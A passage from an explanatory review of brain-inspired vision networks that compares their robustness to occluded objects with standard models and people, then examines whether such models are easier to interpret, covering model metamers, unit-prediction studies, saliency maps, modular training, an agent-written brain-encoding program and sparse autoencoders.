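s = Σ max(Eᵢ, Oᵢ)

where the sum covers all positions in the grid. Eᵢ is the log-probability of the features at position i if the object is visible there, and Oᵢ is the log-probability if something is in front of it. A position that fits the object badly is treated as occluded, which limits how much it can count against the object.

Suppose a bush hides the door and back wheel of a car. The table uses invented log-probabilities, where numbers closer to zero mean a better fit.

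| Position | Car | Bus | Occluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| Windscreen | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| Door (hidden) | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Back wheel (hidden) | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Total without the occluder model | −20 | −18 | |
| Total with the occluder model | −8 | −12 | |

Without the occluder model, the bus wins because the two hidden positions count so heavily against the car. Adding the occluder model prevents any position from scoring below −3, so the car wins. The calculation also maps the occluder, since the occluder model has the higher score at exactly the two hidden positions.

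Kortylewski and colleagues tested this on photographs of vehicles that really were partly hidden by other objects, taken from MS-COCO, a large public collection. The table gives accuracy when 60 to 80% of the vehicle was hidden. ResNeXt is a convolutional network related to ResNet, and the CompositionalNet was built on ResNeXt's features.

| Training images | ResNeXt | CompositionalNet |
|---|---|---|
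| Unoccluded vehicles from another collection | 75.3% | 87.7% |
| Unoccluded vehicles from MS-COCO | 73.9% | 91.8% |
| The same, plus copies with artificial occluders | 89.0% | 91.8% |

The CompositionalNet had a large advantage when neither network had trained on occluded objects, but data augmentation removed most of it. The remaining lead of 2.8 points amounts to two photographs, since the test set had only 73 at this level of occlusion. The small remaining difference counts against premise 4, that simpler methods do not give the same gain, at least when an engineer can add occluders to the training images.

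The advantage was also smaller with more varied objects. On 100 ImageNet categories with 60 to 80% of the object hidden, the better of two CompositionalNets scored 16.0%, while a ResNeXt trained on images with random patches removed scored 10.5%. On unoccluded images, the ResNeXt led 97.1% to 94.2%.

### Real occlusion in 23 categories

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, compared convolutional networks, transformers, a CompositionalNet and people on the same real occlusions. Their dataset, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), contains about 88,000 images in 23 categories, cropped from videos. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, then trained further on unoccluded IRUO images. Twenty people each classified 200 images from a subset of 552. The human averages exclude two people who did consistently worse than others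 on the same images.

| | Type | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | transformer | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT-B with CutMix | transformer | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | convolutional | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| ViT-B | transformer | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
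| VGG-16 | convolutional | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet | part-based | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

Neither Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, nor CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, made much difference overall. The subset has 184 images at each level of occlusion, so Swin's deficit of 2.8 points at the highest level is about five images. Results on this kind of occlusion therefore give little support to Premise 1, that human vision withstands changes that break standard models.

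The transformers' lead comes from Swin and DeiT. On the full test set of about 26,000 images, the plain ViT-B did about as well as ResNeXt-50, but slightly worse when more than half the object was hidden. The transformers were also considerably larger than the 50-layer convolutional networks, so architecture may not be the only reason for the lead.

CompositionalNet also came last on the full test set, with 32.1% accuracy when more than half the object was hidden, compared with 43.0% for VGG-16. Kassaw and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of scenes and categories in IRUO. The choice of categories may also have mattered. CompositionalNets had done best on vehicles, but Kassaw and colleagues removed the boat and vehicle categories because those had too few unoccluded examples. Many of the remaining categories are animals, whose parts move relative to one another, so a few fixed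 maps may describe them poorly. Kortylewski and colleagues had named animals as an area for improvement.

Accuracy fell at roughly the same rate in most of the networks, so those that were more accurate on unoccluded images were usually more accurate on occluded ones too. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none of the networks has a special advantage under occlusion. Taori and colleagues had found a similar pattern for new architectures under natural distribution shifts.

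They also tested whether artificial occluders, which most earlier studies used, rank networks reliably. They covered unoccluded IRUO objects with boxes, textures, noise and cut-out objects. The ranking of the 14 network versions was far from random across occluder types (p < 0.00000001), but this result doesn't mean that every network keeps its rank. The plain ViT-B ranked eighth when real objects hid up to half of the target, but last with every artificial occluder.

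### Seeing through fences and leaves

Standard networks have more trouble recognising an object when the occluder has many small gaps, as a fence or foliage does. Kassaw and colleagues call this diffuse occlusion, and measure it by the share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not part of the occluder. They tested it with artificial grey lines and grids, so the evidence about real fences and leaves is indirect.

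When solid boxes hid most of the object, Swin and people did about equally well. This fits the LAION-C results, where the best network did much better than the best person on photographs partly covered by shapes or stickers. With lines and grids, people did clearly better than Swin. At the highest level, where 70 to 90% of the object was hidden, the gap between people and Swin was about 9 points wider than with boxes.

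In a second experiment, the occluders were evenly spaced squares 1 to 16 pixels wide. Squares 4 pixels wide or smaller lowered Swin's accuracy relative to people's more than larger squares did. Kassaw and colleagues suggest this happens because transformers divide an image into patches, which in Swin are typically 4 by 4 pixels. When 16-pixel squares hide half the image, many patches can remain completely clear for self-attention to use, whereas single-pixel dots covering the same area hide about 8 of the 16 pixels in every patch. Only five people classified 50 images each in each experiment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, diffuse occlusion supports premise 1 better than solid occluders do.

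### The colour of the occluder

The occluders that most impair recognition can also differ between networks and people. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) placed horizontal stripes over 80 ImageNet photographs. The stripes were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. People saw a striped picture and then an unstriped one, each for 150 ms, and judged whether the two objects belonged to the same category.

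The 165 participants were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with stripes in object colours and 85.5% with stripes in scene colours. Among the three kinds of stripe, only the difference between black and scene colours was statistically significant. Stripes that match the scene may work like camouflage, making it harder to tell where the object ends.

The networks had to choose among 1,000 categories, so only the order of the conditions can be compared with the human results. Two of the three transformers, ViT and MaxViT, also did worst with scene colours, although the differences were small. Three older convolutional networks, ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, showed the reverse pattern and did worst with black stripes. King and colleagues suggest that scene colours help these networks classify the picture. Alternatively, black stripes may create stronger edges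 that disrupt the networks' filters more.

The third transformer, Swin, behaved like the convolutional networks. It had come closest to human accuracy in Kassaw and colleagues' comparison, so a network can be almost as accurate as people on occluded objects even when the occluders that are difficult for it differ from those that are difficult for people.

King and colleagues also used colour in data augmentation. They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet with square patches over parts of the pictures, then tested it on pictures with patches in the image's own colours. Accuracy was 61.6% without patches in training, 62.3% with black patches and 65.7% with patches in the image's own colours. The last model was tested on the same kind of patches it was trained on, but using the image's colours took little extra effort and also slightly improved accuracy on clean images.

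## Whether brain-inspired models are easier to interpret

Some parts of brain-inspired models are easy to understand, but there is little evidence that the models as a whole are easier to understand than standard networks. A V1 front end consists of readable equations, but the trained layers after it remain opaque. In one experiment, people recognised much less in images made from a network with a V1 front end than in those made from a network with an ordinary signal-processing fix. The most readable model, which an AI agent wrote as a program in 2026, predicts activity in the higher visual areas less accurately than AlexNet does.

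### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that researchers have never agreed on a definition of interpretability. In claims about brain-inspired models, the term has at least four meanings, each with its own test.

| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| The parts have stated functions | Someone can write down what each part computes without running the network |
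| The units are predictable | People who have seen what activates a unit can tell which new images will activate it |
| Explanations survive interventions | An explanation correctly predicts what happens when an experimenter removes or changes a part |
| The parts have counterparts in the brain | Each part corresponds to a named brain area |

A network can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, researchers can call a block of CORnet-S "V4" without knowing what its units compute. A unit might respond reliably to wheels even though the rest of the network doesn't use its output. People could predict that unit's activity accurately, but switching it off would not make the network worse at recognising cars. Predicting the effect of an intervention is therefore a harder test, and it matters most to an engineer who wants to correct a mistake.

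### One readable layer

On its own, VOneNet's front end passes all four tests. For example, one channel might have a Gabor filter tuned to vertical stripes at two cycles per degree. A reader can tell from the equation what the channel detects, and can predict that, on average, it will respond to a picket fence at the right distance but not to a clear sky. Setting the channel to zero removes its response to those stripes. V1 also has cells much like this channel.

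VOneNet's front end does not explain why the network labels a picture a dog. That depends on how the ResNet-50 behind it combines the front end's channels, using weights learned in the usual way. The front end also replaces only the first layer, which has 9,408 of an ordinary ResNet-50's roughly 25.6 million weights. VOneNet removes those weights but learns at least 32,768 others (512 × 64) to compress the front end's 512 channels to 64, so it has slightly more learned weights than an ordinary ResNet-50.

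The first layer of a standard deep network was already the easiest to interpret. AlexNet learned first-layer filters that look like Gabor functions without being modeled on the brain. Zimmermann and colleagues left the first convolutional layers out of their interpretability tests because people can inspect those filters directly.

A component's stated function can also be a poor guide to its importance. EVNet's equations describe its V1 block precisely, but a reader would probably not guess from them that the block is close to redundant. Piper and colleagues found this by training networks without it.

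### From understanding the brain to understanding the model

The case for interpretability often starts from the brain. In a news item from INESC-ID (2025), a research institute in Lisbon, EVNet's developer Lucas Piper argues that algorithms aligned with the human brain are "already more inherently understandable". A longer article, the Champalimaud Foundation's *Building an AI that “sees” like we do* (2025), presents interpretability as a major advantage of such models. The main contributions that Piper and colleagues list in their paper concern robustness and similarity to primate vision, so the claim about understanding rests on an argument. It needs three premises:

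- The model computes in the same way as the brain.
- People understand how the brain computes better than they understand a trained network.
- That understanding carries over to the model.

Similar activity is weak evidence that a model computes the way the brain does. Suppose one network calculates x² − y² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, while another multiplies x + y by x − y. Their outputs always agree, but an explanation of the first would mislead anyone trying to repair the second. Measures of similarity can also disagree. VOneNet predicts the responses of V1 neurons better than EVNet does, but EVNet's units are closer to V1 in their tuning to properties such as stripe width and size.

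Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, makes a similar point in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). Several models may tell faces apart equally well, but some may do so in ways entirely different from the brain's. Kriegeskorte and others therefore design images that the models classify differently, such as a digit that one model labels a 3 and another a 7, and ask people what they see. This can rule out some models, but two models that match people's answers on every such image could still work differently inside.

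The premise that people understand the brain is reasonable for V1 but doubtful further along the ventral stream. Neuroscientists can write equations for a simple cell, but they have nothing comparable for IT and still disagree about what cortical maps are for. Many of them build networks hoping to explain the brain, and according to the Champalimaud Foundation's article, EVNet should help with this too. That is a sensible research programme, but researchers can't use a brain area to interpret part of a model if they need the model to understand that area.

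Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that the claim is comparative. EVNet can be easier to understand than a network whose every layer was learned in training, even without a complete theory of vision. Neuroscience also supplies methods, not just facts. Piper and colleagues showed their model cells drifting stripes of different widths, sizes and contrasts, as a physiologist would, and compared the results with published measurements from real cells. Those measurements provide a standard for judging a model cell that behaves strangely, and no such standard exists for a unit in the middle of a ResNet-50.

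The reply holds for the front end, where the functions are known. For the rest of the network, the claim needs direct evidence that copying early vision makes the later layers easier to interpret.

### Images that look the same to a network

One way to get such evidence is to find out what a layer ignores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, began with a photograph x₀ and recorded the activity h(x₀) that it produced in one layer. They then started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the noise image x to reduce

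distance = ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ / ‖h(x₀)‖

while keeping the network's weights fixed. The result is a model metamer, an image that produces nearly the same activity as the photograph in that layer. For a very small example, take a layer with one unit that adds two pixel values. The pairs (3, 1) and (2, 2) both give 4, so they are metamers, and no later layer can tell them apart.

If a network discards only the information that people discard, people should recognise its metamers, which are images that produce almost the same activity in a layer as an original photograph. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers from ten standard networks into 16 categories. People recognised fewer metamers from later layers and performed close to chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. The networks still gave the metamers the same labels as the original photographs. A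 description such as "this layer represents the shape of a dog" is therefore incomplete at best, since an image with no visible dog can produce almost the same activity.

Feather and colleagues also compared three versions of AlexNet in an experiment with 20 people: a standard AlexNet, one with VOneNet's front end, and one with filters to prevent aliasing. Aliasing is the appearance of false patterns when a network discards pixels. For example, keeping every second value of the stripes 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1, 1, which looks like an even surface. Averaging neighbouring values first gives 0.5 throughout and avoids the error.

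The V1 and anti-aliasing versions were about equally robust to adversarial attacks, and both were more robust than the standard one. But people recognised the anti-aliasing network's metamers much more often than the V1 network's (p < 0.0001). The gain was mostly in the middle layers and small in the final ones. Feather and colleagues note that biological vision also avoids aliasing, but the method used here comes from ordinary signal processing. This was a controlled human test of a brain-inspired network, but comparing the two robust versions doesn't show whether a V1 front end is better than none.

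Other kinds of resemblance to human vision didn't help much either:

- Training on images with painted textures, which increases shape bias, did not make metamers more recognisable.
- Across 26 networks, similarity to V1, V2, V4 or IT did not significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were.
- HMAX, the hand-designed model of the ventral stream from 1999, gave results analogous to those of the standard networks.

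Feather and colleagues found that every version of adversarial training they tried made metamers easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so the benefit seems to come from something in the training other than robustness.

A metamer is only one of many images that a layer treats alike, and the search method affects which one is found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search that doesn't use gradients and looks for images far from the original photograph. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised the images found this way far more often than they recognised metamers. The test used networks rather than people, but the result suggests that standard networks are insensitive to some changes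 that leave an image recognisable, as well as to some that make it unrecognisable.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also found that metamers from the late layers of single networks were unrecognisable, but that images adjusted to suit several networks in turn could look natural. Feather and colleagues had found that people tend to recognise a network's metamers when other networks recognise them too. Much of what makes a network hard to understand may therefore be peculiar to that network, and a brain-inspired front end leaves most of those peculiarities in place.

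### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people can predict which images activate individual units. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then saw two new photographs and chose the one that would activate the unit more. The interpretability score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 50%. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks.

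None of the nine networks was brain-inspired, but the results are relevant to the idea that human-like models are easier to understand. With photographs as examples, scores were about 80% for all the networks. Units were no more predictable in networks that classified images more like people, in larger networks, or in networks trained on more data. Two modern designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored below GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

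The 80% figure also overstates how interpretable all the networks are, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activity. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, scores dropped sharply. People had learned what activates a unit most, but not necessarily how it responds to ordinary pictures.

Researchers could use the same task to compare VOneNet directly with a matched ResNet-50. Testing 84 units in each model, with 30 people per unit, would take 5,040 responses. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that 200,000 responses would cost around $25,000, so this experiment would cost about $630. The units should come from layers after the front end, since including front-end units would make the result too easy to predict.

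### Saliency maps and clearer gradients

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly influenced a network's answer. The simplest kind gives pixel i the value

sᵢ = |∂z / ∂xᵢ|

where z is the network's score for the category it chose and xᵢ is the pixel's value. A high value means that a slight change to the pixel would change the score a lot, which is different from saying that the pixel contributed a lot. Suppose the score is a + b but cannot exceed 1, and features a and b both equal 1. A slight change to either leaves the score at 1, so both have a saliency of zero. Yet the score would fall to 0 if both disappeared.

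Brain-inspired models can make saliency mapping harder. A map made from the loss gradient would usually have been blank for Brendel and Bethge's saturated networks. Anyone making a saliency map of VOneNet would have to average many runs because of the model's noise.

Some saliency maps look convincing regardless of what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced very similar maps. Such a map may trace the outline of a dog only because the method picks out edges.

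Adversarially trained networks usually have clearer gradients, for a reason that a short calculation brings out. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the highest loss the attacker can reach is roughly

L(x) + ε Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

for small ε. Training on attacked images lowers this whole quantity, so the network pays a price for every pixel to which its loss is sensitive. Sensitivity to faint, scattered patterns becomes expensive, and what remains tends to follow the visible object.

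Zimmermann and colleagues' results suggest that clearer gradients help people interpret a model, though only to a point. They showed some participants synthetic images, made by following a unit's gradient, instead of photographs. These images were significantly more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but photographs were still far more helpful for both. VOneNet also resists weak attacks, so its gradients might be clearer too. However, it did poorly in the metamer test, which is a reason not to assume that a robust model is also clearer.

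### Do maps make functions easier to find?

Topographic networks are easy to visualise because units with similar responses form patches. But a visualisation can be improved without changing the network, as Doshi and Konkle did with their self-organising map.

A map is more useful if it helps an experimenter find the units responsible for a decision. The map of an All-TNN helped somewhat by showing which areas were relatively safe to remove. Ranka and colleagues found that topographic training concentrated "causal circuits" without improving "neuron monosemanticity", to use the terms in their paper's title. A monosemantic neuron responds to one kind of thing, such as wheels, rather than to a mixture of unrelated things. A map may therefore narrow the search for important units without making any single unit easier to describe.

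Brain-inspired modular training goes further by shortening the connections between units, as cortical maps may do. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each unit a position and added the cost of its connections to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ Σ d · |w|

d = A · |x − x′| + y

Here w is the weight of a connection, x and x′ are the positions of the two units across their layers, y is the distance between layers, and A sets how much sideways distance matters. With A at 2 and y at 0.1, a connection straight up has a length of 0.1. One that also crosses half the width of the layer has a length of 1.1, so the same weight is penalized eleven times as much. Training removes many long connections and leaves groups of units that are connected mostly to each other.

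The method also swaps pairs of units within a layer when this shortens their connections. Each unit's weights move with it, so the swap doesn't change what the network computes. Swapping alone only improves the drawing of the network, but it can affect the final network because shorter connections are penalized less and are more likely to remain after further training.

On small problems, the drawings showed real structure. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to calculate two formulas with different inputs, it split into two separate parts. On MNIST digits, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%.

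Seeing the modules was not enough to explain them, however. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 (so that 58 + 3 gives 2) formed three visible modules, and the drawing showed which parts to remove to test them. Removing any one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, which showed that the modules depended on one another. Liu and colleagues found the drop quite surprising. They compare the arrangement to majority voting, but if each module had simply voted for the right answer, the remaining two should have been enough.

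In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether modules help a program find the units that perform a function, in this case detecting circles in MNIST digits. The program ran a network on an 8 and on a 3, copied one unit's activity from the first run into the second, and checked whether the output moved towards the output for an 8. The units with the largest effect formed a circuit. The table shows how far the circuit's output differed from the full network's, so lower is better.

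| Training | Circles | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 |
| Penalty on all weights, regardless of distance | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| Brain-inspired modular training | 1.27 | 1.33 |

L1 regularisation, a standard engineering technique that penalises connections without regard to distance, provided 86% of the improvement for circles and 99% for straight lines. Most of the benefit therefore came from having fewer strong connections, whatever their length. The search was less than 3% faster with modular training than with ordinary training. Nainani warns that removing connections may leave units that each respond to several unrelated things, which would make a small circuit hard to read. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works on larger problems.

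### A vision model written as a program

A more radical approach avoids training the visual features altogether. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write a model's filters and weights directly in code. In this method, called iWSP, a fixed program scores each version, and the agent revises the code and explains the change. The agent is not allowed to use backpropagation or any other kind of training.

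For vision, the aim was to predict functional MRI responses to photographs. After 600 rounds, the agent had produced a program of 865 lines with 14 explicit computations. The program begins with Gabor filters and divisive normalisation, much like a model of V1. Later steps measure how sharply contours bend, classify patterns of shading as pits, ridges or bumps, and calculate which features occur together. A linear formula fitted to the recordings then combines the program's 9,996 outputs to predict the activity at each point in the brain.

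Mehta and colleagues tested the finished program on people and photographs from another dataset. In early visual cortex, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.443 with the recorded activity. This was about as good as AlexNet and better than the best of seven classical models, which scored 0.400. In ventral visual cortex, which includes the higher areas, the program scored 0.317, which was better than the best classical model (0.256) but worse than AlexNet (0.391).

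This is strong evidence that a vision model can consist of explicitly stated functions, from the image to its final features, and still compete with a trained network, at least in early vision. The gap between them appears further along the ventral stream, where people also know least about what the brain computes. Mehta and colleagues suggest this is because the agent combined familiar one- or two-step computations instead of building a deep hierarchy. The program predicts brain activity rather than naming objects, so it can't yet replace an image classifier.

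To test whether the program was understandable, Mehta and colleagues had an AI model summarise it in 185 words, then asked fresh sessions of the same model to rebuild the program from the summary. The rebuilt versions had an average correlation of 0.451 on the original dataset, which is 92% of the original program's 0.488. But ordinary Gabor filters with normalisation already reach 0.430, so the rebuilt versions kept only 37% of the program's improvement over those filters. The test also relied on an AI model to interpret the summary, and a person might do better or worse.

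Understanding each computation isn't enough to tell which ones matter. One of the shading computations accounts for 38% of the fitted model's prediction in V1. But when Mehta and colleagues removed it and refitted the formula, the variance explained fell by only 1.5%, because other computations carried much the same information. In V1, 96% of the explained variance could not be attributed to any single computation. They therefore take the program to show which computations can predict the brain's responses, but don't claim that the brain uses them.

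### Sparse autoencoders for standard models

Engineers can also build a tool to interpret a standard network without changing the network itself. Single units are often hard to interpret because a network can represent more features than it has units. Suppose two units represent a dog as (1, 0), a wheel as (0, 1) and a leaf as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to both dogs and leaves, so it is hard to interpret on its own.

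A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It converts a layer's activity h into a longer list of features f, and then reconstructs h from that list:

f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second favours using few features at a time. In the example, the autoencoder could describe (0.7, 0.7) as a dog and a wheel at strength 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4, or as one leaf at strength 1. Because the leaf gives the lower total, the autoencoder learns a separate feature for it.

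In 2025, Pach and colleagues applied this method to a vision transformer, training sparse autoencoders on CLIP's image network. They reported that the new features were much more monosemantic than the network's original units. In a basic intervention test, changing those features also altered the text a multimodal model produced about a picture. Zimmermann and colleagues' scores may therefore understate how interpretable standard networks are, since their task assumed that each feature belongs to a single unit.

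Sparse autoencoders also have limits. They never reconstruct a network's activations perfectly, so their features may leave out something the network uses. Different settings can produce different features, and someone still has to work out what each one means. Even finding a clear feature for wheels doesn't show how the network detects them, whereas a Gabor filter's equation specifies exactly how it detects a stripe.

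The autoencoder is more practical for engineers because it works on an existing large network without reducing its accuracy. Engineers could also use it on the trained layers of VOneNet or EVNet. If those layers had clearer features than the same layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, that would be the first good sign that a readable front end makes the rest of a network easier to understand.
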